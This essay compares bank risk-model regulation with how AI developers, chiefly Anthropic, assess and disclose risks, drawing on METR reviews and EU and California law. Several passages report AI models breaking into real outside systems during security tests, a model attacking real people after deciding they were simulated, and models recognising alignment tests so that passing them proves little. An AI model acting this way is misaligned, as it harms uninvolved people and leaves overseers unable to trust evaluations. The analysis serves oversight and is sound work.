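A finding of just under two is perhaps not suspicious, because any quantity that grows steadily passes just below a threshold before crossing it, and Anthropic determined in November that it had reached this one. But dropping the pause did not remove every reason to avoid finding that the threshold had been reached. A company that announces it has automated much of its own research can expect attention from regulators and the press, whatever its policy requires. We can't tell from one report how much of the old pressure remains.

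### Taking pressure off the assessors

An obvious remedy is to have people with no stake in the launch do the assessment. An assessor whose bonus or shares depend on the product can feel the pressure even without instructions from management. Outsiders feel less of it, though they depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, relying solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. This is to Anthropic's credit, but it could have blocked a less welcome review.

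METR got much fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose the fact of any redaction, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Independence removes a motive for getting the answer wrong, but it doesn't resolve uncertainty about the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

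In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research goes further and proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. It argues that testers who see only the final version of a model miss risks that arise earlier, during internal use, and can't check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but the reasoning is sound. However, embedded evaluators may come to share their hosts' assumptions, and even QinetiQ, which was independent, signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading it.

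Another remedy is to set the criteria before anyone knows the result. This leaves less room to move the threshold, although it can leave plenty of room for choice in how to measure. Months before the August report, Anthropic had settled on a factor of two as its threshold, and METR and the company could still read the evidence differently. But outsiders could see what the disagreement was about. If the threshold had been a phrase such as "substantial acceleration", they would have had nothing to compare with 1.97.

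A company can also default to caution when it is uncertain, as Anthropic's old rule did. This worked for Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards were ready, but the pressure Karnofsky describes arose under the same rule. Because this default makes uncertainty a burden for the company, the pressure shifts to claiming that the evidence is good enough to rule the danger out. The company may respond by investing in better tests, as the Basel incentive is meant to encourage. It may also come to prefer tests that models tend to pass. The default is most useful when caution places little burden on the company.

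This suggests attaching smaller consequences to each finding. Staff have less reason to fear a worrying result if it removes one permission from an internal model, or adds one filter to a public one, than if it stops the next training run. The capital formula does something like this automatically for banks. But a developer that responds to each new warning with one more small precaution may never reach the point of stopping, even when the warnings together would justify it.

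### No defaults to count

Suppose a bank has 10,000 small loans and estimates a probability of default of 0.5 per cent, so it expects 50 defaults in the coming year. If the true figure is 1 per cent, it will see about 100. A recession could explain one bad year, but after several the bank will know that its estimate is wrong, even if nobody there wanted to find out.

Suppose an AI developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models at 0.1 per cent, and a critic puts it at 1 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the developer's estimate by a factor of only about 1.09, which is almost no evidence about who is right. Excluding the critic's figure at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, even if the models never changed, and developers replace them every few months. The developer could sincerely use its estimate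 in every decision and never find out that it was ten times too low. Years without a catastrophe might even reassure the developer, as years without an accident reassured the people responsible for the Nimrod.

Developers can learn something from near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into outside companies' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while collecting material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the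 search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious.

The wider search was thorough and gave the company a fairly reliable count. But a break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it was discovered because an outside evaluator needed the files. A bank learns of a default when the payment doesn't arrive, whereas an AI company may have to look for incidents and can learn only from the ones it finds.

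Even with a complete count of near misses, a developer would lack evidence of how often they lead to disaster. It might count four break-ins in a year and estimate that one in a thousand would do so, but the second number would be a guess. A bank estimating its loan losses has records for both parts of the calculation, because it sees how many borrowers default and how much it recovers from each.

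Some parts of an AI risk assessment get quick feedback. A company can measure how often outside testers defeat its filters, or how often the filters block harmless questions. Anthropic learned within weeks that its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had missed the worst behaviour. The Basel argument applies quite well to claims of this kind. A developer that bases decisions on its forecasts of misbehaviour will soon see whether the forecasts were accurate, provided it writes them down and compares them with what happened.

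### Models that recognise a test

Developers cannot wait for catastrophes, so they depend on tests, which work only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before release. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

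A model can notice a test and behave no differently, but Anthropic's own figures are more direct evidence on whether noticing affects behaviour. The company used tools that read a model's internal states, and had a judge score each test transcript for signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the level that counts as a clear sign, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody knows how far to discount the results.

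Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would recognise the test. Suppose a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nearly five. If the dangerous model recognises the test and behaves safely during it, so that it passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.06, though the company would see the same result.

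A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

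Following that advice means treating a failed test as strong evidence and a pass as weaker evidence. Using the results in decisions would not correct a misleading pass. A company that bases every release on its tests has a strong reason to keep them up to date, but if its models recognise the tests and pass for that reason, its releases will go ahead just as smoothly. Heavy use might even make a test less accurate, because developers who keep adjusting a model's training until it passes may teach it to pass the test without making it safer.

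### Where Basel stopped trusting the models

Banks have a milder version of the missing feedback problem. Large companies and other banks seldom default, so even a big lender has few losses from which to estimate how much it would recover after a default. In its December 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss given default and exposure at default for these borrowers. Banks may still estimate the probability of default, subject to a minimum, but the rules now set loss given default, at 40 per cent for an ordinary unsecured loan to a large non-financial company. The Committee also ended the use of internal models for shareholdings.

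The European Union put these reforms into law through a 2024 regulation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Outline CRR III / CRD VI* (2024). The trade press article *A-IRB to lose credit risk reach under Basel III* used the Committee's data to show that banks in the Americas would calculate about 40 per cent of their risk-weighted assets with internal models under the full rules, down from 67 per cent. The reforms also dropped the expectation that a bank using the IRB approach should eventually extend it to nearly all its loans. Schlam and Woyand report that the European Banking Authority supported this change, arguing that models may be counterproductive for supervisors where loans are poorly suited to modelling.

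Banks did use their estimates for large companies. A loan of several hundred million dollars gets far more attention from senior managers than a small business overdraft, and a mistake on it costs more. If reliance were enough to make an estimate trustworthy, these should have been among the safest figures to leave to the banks. The Committee no longer let banks set them because there was too little experience to check them against. This helps explain why the Committee had called the use test a supplement to validation. Use can give people a reason to correct an error, but they still need a way to find it.

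For AI, then, the argument that use improves accuracy applies to the parts of an assessment that experience can contradict and whose errors hurt the company. These include forecasts of how a model will behave in internal use and how well the safeguards will hold up. A supervisor who saw a company using these forecasts to make decisions could reasonably trust them more. An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe meets neither condition. A company's reliance on that estimate shows that it believes the number, or at least is willing to act on it, but the supervisor needs other reasons to believe it.

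The equivalent of the Committee's solution would be minimum safeguards for models above some level of capability, which a developer could not reduce by producing a reassuring assessment. The Committee could draw on decades of losses across many banks when it chose its 40 per cent. A supervisor of AI developers would have no such record and would have to rely on judgement, as the developers do, but it would not have a product of its own waiting for release.

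## Whether the published assessment matches what the company believes

A supervisor who can't check an estimate against outcomes may still be able to check it against what else the firm does. If a bank tells its regulator that a borrower is safe but charges that borrower as though default were likely, the price is probably the better guide to what the bank thinks. The Basel rules let the estimate and the price differ if the bank can explain why, so the supervisor has to look for differences that need explaining.

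### Reading a belief off a price

Go back to the $1 million loan with an LGD of 45 per cent. The bank reports a PD of 1 per cent, so its expected loss is 0.45 per cent of the loan, or $4,500 a year. The interest it charges has to cover the cost of the money, the bank's running costs, a return for its owners and the expected loss. Suppose the lending desk's pricing sheet puts the charge for expected loss at 1.125 per cent of the loan, or $11,250. Turning the formula round gives the PD on which the desk is acting:

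implied PD = charge for expected loss ÷ LGD = 1.125% ÷ 45% = 2.5%

Under the simplified capital formula used earlier (with R at 0.2), a PD of 2.5 per cent requires about $105,000 of capital, but the bank holds $61,000.

A higher loss given default (LGD) could not explain the gap alone. With a probability of default (PD) of 1 per cent, the LGD would have to be 112.5 per cent, which is more than the whole loan. The length of the loan and the state of the economy are better explanations. On a ten-year loan, the desk is right to look beyond the first year's PD. The PD that a bank reports is also meant to be a long-run average, whereas a desk setting prices in a recession will look at current conditions. A supervisor can test both explanations on other loans. If the length of the loan is the reason, the gap should disappear on one-year loans, and if the recession is the reason, it should shrink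 or reverse in a boom. A gap that persists on short loans in good years is much harder to excuse.

All this depends on seeing the pricing sheet. An outsider who knows only the interest rate can't separate the charge for expected loss from the profit margin, and might mistake a high margin at a bank with few competitors for a sign that the bank distrusts its own ratings.

### German banks after 2007

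Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, ran a version of this check on German banks. Germany introduced the IRB approach in 2007. The large banks that adopted it moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model, in an order planned years ahead. For several years, therefore, each bank estimated default probabilities for two sets of loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirements for only one set.

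The researchers worked out interest rates by matching Bundesbank loan records with the banks' income statements. Their most persuasive comparison concerns firms that borrowed from two IRB banks at once, where one bank had already moved its loan to the new approach and the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been close. The banks whose capital requirements depended on the estimate reported systematically lower default probabilities, yet charged higher interest.

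The interest rates predicted defaults better than the reported probabilities did. Actual default rates on the IRB loans exceeded the reported probabilities by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the models underestimated defaults every year until the data ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery. For a loan with a reported PD of 1 per cent, an error of that size means a true PD of 1.5 to 2 per cent. At the true PD, the simplified formula would require $78,000 to $93,000 of capital, but the bank would hold $61,000.

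Some banks might have charged higher interest only because their customers had nowhere else to borrow. Behn and colleagues tested this using the capital formula, under which the same cut in PD saves more capital on a safer loan. Cutting a PD from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves about $22,300 of capital on the $1 million loan, but cutting it from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent saves only about $7,400. A bank that understates PDs to save capital should therefore do it most for its safest borrowers, and market power would not explain that pattern. The researchers found the effect at every level of risk, but it was much stronger among low-PD loans. It was also stronger at banks on the advanced approach, which have more to estimate. This does not prove that anyone set out to deceive the supervisor, because a modeller who always chose the more flattering of two defensible methods would produce much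 the same pattern.

In one sense, these banks were clearly using their estimates. Banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not, and they favoured firms with low reported PDs, which needed less capital. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform tied lending more closely to the estimates while the estimates lost their connection with actual defaults. A bank could probably have shown its supervisor those lending figures as evidence that it passed the use test, but the supervisor would have learned more by comparing the estimates with the bank's prices.

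A supervisor who can't see prices can compare firms with one another, as economists did with American syndicated loans. Behn and colleagues cite a 2013 Basel Committee study in which banks' risk estimates varied widely even for identical exposures. They also cite Becker and Opp, who found that insurers' capital fell a good deal after regulators gave them more discretion in calculating it. Such comparisons can show that at least one firm's estimate is wrong, but not whether that firm knew it.

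### What an AI developer has in place of a price

Some of an AI developer's actions can be evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, because they make more sense under some beliefs than others. Its prices don't show this, because it doesn't charge customers for the expected cost of a catastrophe.

| Conduct | What it might reveal | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | How fast the company expects its models to improve, and which dangers it thinks could damage the business | Lawyers add warnings to guard against lawsuits, and executives want to attract investors |
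| Board papers | The officers' own estimate and how sure they are of it | The officers may be seeking approval for a plan |
| Limits on staff use of a model | How far the company trusts the model | Secrecy, or a shortage of computing power |
| Security spending | How harmful the company thinks theft of the model would be | Ordinary protection of trade secrets |
| Customer terms | Which uses the company fears | Legal liability, or imitation of competitors' terms |

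The nearest equivalent to an implied probability of default is probably a funded plan. Suppose a developer's risk report estimates that AI has made its research progress 1.5 times as fast. Two years of progress at the old pace would then take 16 months. If the developer's budget and product schedule assume that the same progress will take 12 months, the company is planning on a factor of 2. It may have a good reason for the difference, such as a large purchase of new chips, but it should be able to give that reason.

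Spending alone is weaker evidence of what a company believes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, cited earlier, and an S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public.) A company that commits this much expects enormous demand for its models, but it could expect that demand whether it thought them safe or dangerous.

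Securities filings seem to be the best evidence on the list because companies face penalties for misleading investors, but a filing has to both attract buyers and warn them, and these aims can conflict. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's original S-1 played down the danger of AI, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and understated how much the company would pay for safety. He also read it as making "closing the loop", the use of AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan, since the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. A company might therefore prefer to give investors a high estimate of AI's effect on its research and people worried about safety a low one. The German banks had a similar reason to keep two sets of figures.

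### Anthropic's August report, in public and in private

In 2026 Anthropic made public statements about this effect in risk reports, system cards and securities filings. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research in any key field.

METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. The staff survey behind the judgement was loosely worded and covered only 16 people, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the rating because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also objected that the argument overlooked an earlier danger, that AI could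 greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

The February report's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but the published evidence did not adequately support it. A bank examiner would ask what had really persuaded the officers who signed it. If they had better evidence, the report should have at least outlined it. Otherwise, they were more confident than they should have been.

By August, the rating for automated research was "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that Anthropic now held this view with noticeably less conviction, because models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, a sign of how heavily the company already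 relied on its models.

This time METR could compare the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

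METR's estimate for one of the company's indicators was 1.97. If, for illustration, that estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true factor is above two would be 46 per cent. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high, which would lower the chance, perhaps to a third. A reader who saw only the public wording, "not yet", would have guessed a much smaller chance.

In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence agreed with its best estimate, and METR accepted the "low" rating. A company can't attach a probability to every sentence in a risk report. Anthropic also gave the private version to an evaluator it must have known might criticise the difference. But this estimate was very close to a threshold, which made its uncertainty the most important thing to report. A bank that reported a probability of default of 1.97 per cent, under a rule that changed at 2 per cent, would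 expect questions about its margin of error.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and researchers who could explain them. METR published its assessment on 5 November. AP (2026) summarised the result as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

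METR's own finding was more guarded. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have surprised them. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, which it called a subjective estimate.

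Anthropic was meanwhile changing its position in its securities filings. In an amended S-1 on 2 November, it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* for the Chinese news site DoNews. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

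Zinner compared this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic did not consider the new model to have met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The statements don't conflict, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But a customer who read only the system card would have formed a quite different impression from an investor who read only the filing.

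The investor also had more recent information. Months pass between risk reports, but Anthropic filed amendments to its S-1 on 2, 10 and 17 November, the last of these being *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). With schedules this different, a company would sometimes tell investors and readers of its risk reports different things without meaning to.

Anthropic had already seen METR's work before it was published, since the company had decided what to redact, so the publication may not be what changed its mind between the second and the tenth. The company may have finished evaluating its data, or it may have decided that "may imminently meet" would be hard to defend once outsiders had read METR's conclusion. A supervisor could find out which by asking for the minutes of the meeting where the officers made the determination.

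Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to the assessment in a post on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that it was hard to say by how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the redacted details would help its competitors.

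Anthropic's defence suggests that it thinks these methods help its research, since it would otherwise have little reason to hide them. But companies protect most of what they know about their own operations, so an outsider can't tell from the redactions whether the methods help by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

### What followed from the determination

A bank that accepts a higher probability of default has to hold more capital the same day. Anthropic's determination had no such automatic consequence, since its policy now requires a delay only in limited circumstances. Before the determination, Anthropic told investors that it was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. According to 杨, it also had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible.

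On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Amodei announced the delays to training and releases. The timing suggests a connection, but the reasons he gave concerned misuse classifiers and monitoring, which would matter at any speed of research. Anthropic's conduct after the determination is consistent with believing it, but would also fit if the company had worried about its safeguards for months and would have delayed anyway.

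The lack of automatic consequences also affects how to read the August wording. German banks saved capital whenever they understated a PD, and they saved the most where they understated it the most. Anthropic gained much less from not crossing its threshold, though it might have avoided some awkward publicity. It seems at least as likely that the company simply preferred a clean sentence to a messy one in a long public report.

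### Date, scope and definition

The supervisor next tests the innocent explanations against the evidence, as a bank supervisor would. For AI developers, some of these explanations fit the evidence well.

The August report described the company as of 15 July, and the determination came 118 days later. If research was accelerating, a factor just below two in July could easily have passed two by November, and an honest company would report both. But the passage of time can't explain why the public and private versions of the August report differed, because both described the company on the same day.

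Published estimates also depend on which models they cover. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the estimates that Anthropic had made public during the autumn. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card, for a Haiku model, put it at about 1.7, and METR's analysis reached about 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic used only internally. This spread could arise without anyone shading the figures, because a trend fitted to public models leaves out the company's most recent progress. But "at least 1.5", though true if the real factor is 1.97, is a strangely low floor for a company whose private August report had already put the central estimate just under two.

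The definition of the threshold changed during the year too. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in its researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July, under which the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI rather than to other causes such as more computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. On Cotra's reading of the two documents, Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 6 November, four days before it announced this.

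A careful company could have disagreed at that point. METR compared the current pace with the average for March 2024 to October 2025, a period that ended with a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy compares it with the *fastest* sustained pace. If the average was 9 points a year on some index and the fastest sustained pace was 10, a company now gaining 18 points a year has doubled the first but reached only 1.8 times the second. The condition about AI's role causes a similar difficulty. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That meets the condition if AI must explain only most of the doubling, but not if it must explain all of it.

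Definitions can also make consistent figures look contradictory. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The published factor was less than two, so the company can appear to be saying different things internally and publicly. Cotra explained how the two figures might be consistent.

Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods, which Cotra, following Anthropic, calls compute multipliers. If the total rate of progress doubles while computing power grows at the same rate as before, better methods have to supply the whole increase. If m is the old rate of growth from methods and c is the rate from computing power, methods must now contribute 2(m + c) − c, or 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times what they did before. This is 2.5 times if c is half of m, and 3 times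 if c equals m. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Better methods depend on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the gain in methods, a factor of 4 to 9. Good ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra ends with a factor of about 10, close to the 12 that staff reported.

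The agreement is suggestive, but the calculation's assumptions could be adjusted to fit many answers. If researchers' work counted for a third of the result instead of half, a 2.5-fold gain in methods would need about 16 times the labour instead of about 6. The polls were also weak evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR had complained in its review of the February report that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The calculation does show that a supervisor shouldn't accuse a developer of hiding a factor of 12 by reporting a factor of two, because the two figures measure different things.

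Anthropic may also not have had a single belief for the public report to match. According to Brinsa, its staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's team was not unanimous about the pace. A bank settles its internal disagreements every time it sets a price, but a developer can go months without settling them, and then whoever writes the risk report picks one number from the range. Someone who always picked the low end would produce a series of reports that was misleading as a whole, even though each figure was defensible, as with the banker who always chose the more flattering method.

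Since July, the threshold has covered the progress Anthropic expects as well as the progress it observes. Its August statement that it had not reached a factor of two described the current pace, whereas its November determination rested on expectations, so the remaining question is what pace Anthropic expected in August. It probably had a forecast by then, because the material it gave METR that autumn included forecasts of a future model's results. If a July forecast already showed the pace passing a factor of two, the company could have announced in August what it announced in November. If the forecasts rose only in September or October, it changed its assessment when its evidence changed, as it should.

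## What current laws require of the link between assessment and decision

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated research and decided when it had met that threshold. Until recently, a developer that ignored such a finding broke only a promise. Laws in Europe and California now impose consequences for breaking some of these promises, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model would give novices serious help in making a biological weapon. Its leaders read the assessment, decide that the commercial benefits are worth the risk, and release the model the next day without extra safeguards. They publish the findings accurately. Whether they have broken the law depends on which of these duties they were under:

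- to have an assessment, which means carrying one out and usually publishing or filing an account of it;
- to consider the assessment when deciding;
- to follow it, by doing what the company's own rules require after such a finding;
- not to release an unsafe model, whatever the assessment concluded.

These leaders had an assessment and considered it. They breached a duty to follow it only if the company's rules required safeguards after such a finding. If the model is as dangerous as the assessment indicates, they also breached any ban on unsafe release.

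### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but Maheshwari and colleagues point out that companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. For signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

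Measure 4.2 has the strongest wording on the link between assessment and decision. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, signatories must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

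The developer in the example would therefore breach the Code, unless it had determined that the risk was acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Measure 4.2 does not set a maximum level, but the Code does constrain the criteria. For most risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify how it uses the tiers and leave a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that users get around, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour, so a company in that position should allow a wider margin the next time it relies on a similar review.

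A company that wanted to release a dangerous model would probably declare the risk acceptable rather than declare it unacceptable and go ahead anyway. A regulator would then have to argue that the justification was inadequate, which is harder than showing that the company broke a rule.

The Code gives the regulator some material for that argument. Before or at release, the company must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a report that includes its reasons for proceeding. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and how it made the decision. The second requirement comes close to asking officers to say in advance which findings would change their minds. If one of the conditions occurs, the company must update the report after a full reassessment.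 The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still give its reasons for proceeding on time, in an interim report.

Some of the Code's record-keeping resembles how banks record overrides. At least every 12 months, a company with a model on the market must review whether it has followed its framework and list any departures, with reasons. It must also keep track of "key decisions" in its risk management and show these records to the AI Office on request. Like the Basel Committee, the drafters did not require a separate file, so a company may compile the material when the office asks.

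The rules on responsibility are looser. A company must define who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed adequate, in which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, but a company can choose another if it suits its structure. Even the Code's own arrangement does not specify who makes the final release decision or whether that person must answer the risk monitor's objections.

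The Code is less clear about models that stay inside a company. It requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes. Before release, the company runs lighter checks at points it has chosen, such as a given amount of computing power or a wider group of users. The ban on proceeding covers "use" as well as sale, and Maheshwari and colleagues note that the Code's definition of use includes the company's own. But they add that the AI Act does not explicitly specify whether internal use is in scope, so a company could contest a penalty over a model it never planned to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

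### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The percentage is the larger figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

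Article 91 of the EU AI Act matters most for a use test because it lets the AI Office ask how a company reached its decision and compare the answer with the reasons in the company's report. If the office is not satisfied, it can test the model itself. Bank examiners have similar powers, but they also have a large staff and decades of practice. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

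The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about the safety of the most advanced models and others about copyright and transparency. That would be about one company for each member of the evaluation unit, though other staff presumably handle much of the work. Mätzler, a lawyer writing on 2 December, still treated these requests as the sign that active enforcement had begun. Requesting information is a reasonable first step, but until the office publishes a decision, nobody outside it can know how weak a justification must be to count as a breach.

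The office also depends on companies and their staff for information. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help. After OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who handled the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including reviewing assessments and the adequacy of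 safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use it extensively inside the company.

This clause is the closest the Californian law comes to a use test, and it covers internal deployment, which most release rules do not. But it only requires the company to describe how it reviews assessments. A separate duty to comply with the framework obliges the company to carry out the reviews. What the law requires of a developer therefore depends largely on what the developer wrote in its framework. Maheshwari and colleagues make the same point about California and New York, whose laws set no minimum standard for such plans.

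If the developer in the example had committed in its framework not to release a model that helps novices make weapons until certain safeguards were in place, releasing the model would break that commitment and therefore the law. If it had instead committed to having senior officers review the assessment and weigh it against the benefits, it would have complied, because its officers did that.

The law thus exposes companies to penalties only if they make clear promises. Anthropic turned many of its requirements into recommendations less than eight weeks after the law took effect. It gave reasons other than the risk of penalties, and they may well be the true ones, but any developer's lawyers would now advise against firm commitments.

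A company can also change a firm commitment before it restricts a release. After a material change to its framework, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic amended its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Under the current law, a company on the same timetable could publish the amendment as late as 13 June, three weeks after the release. The statute does not settle whether the old version binds the company until then. A court might decide that it does, since the law requires a company to comply with its published framework.

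The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million. California's law gives no official the power to stop a release, so a company could treat the fine as a cost of going ahead, although the lawsuit might hurt it more than the fine.

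SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. This may be the most useful provision for a use test. In its framework, a company usually claims that assessments inform its decisions. If officers had settled on a release before the assessors began, and the company then announced that it had followed its framework, the Attorney General could argue that the announcement was misleading without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

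The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect the wording that troubled METR in Anthropic's August report, because the wording matched the company's best estimate. The wording was also about the speed of AI research, whereas the law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or a model that evades control.

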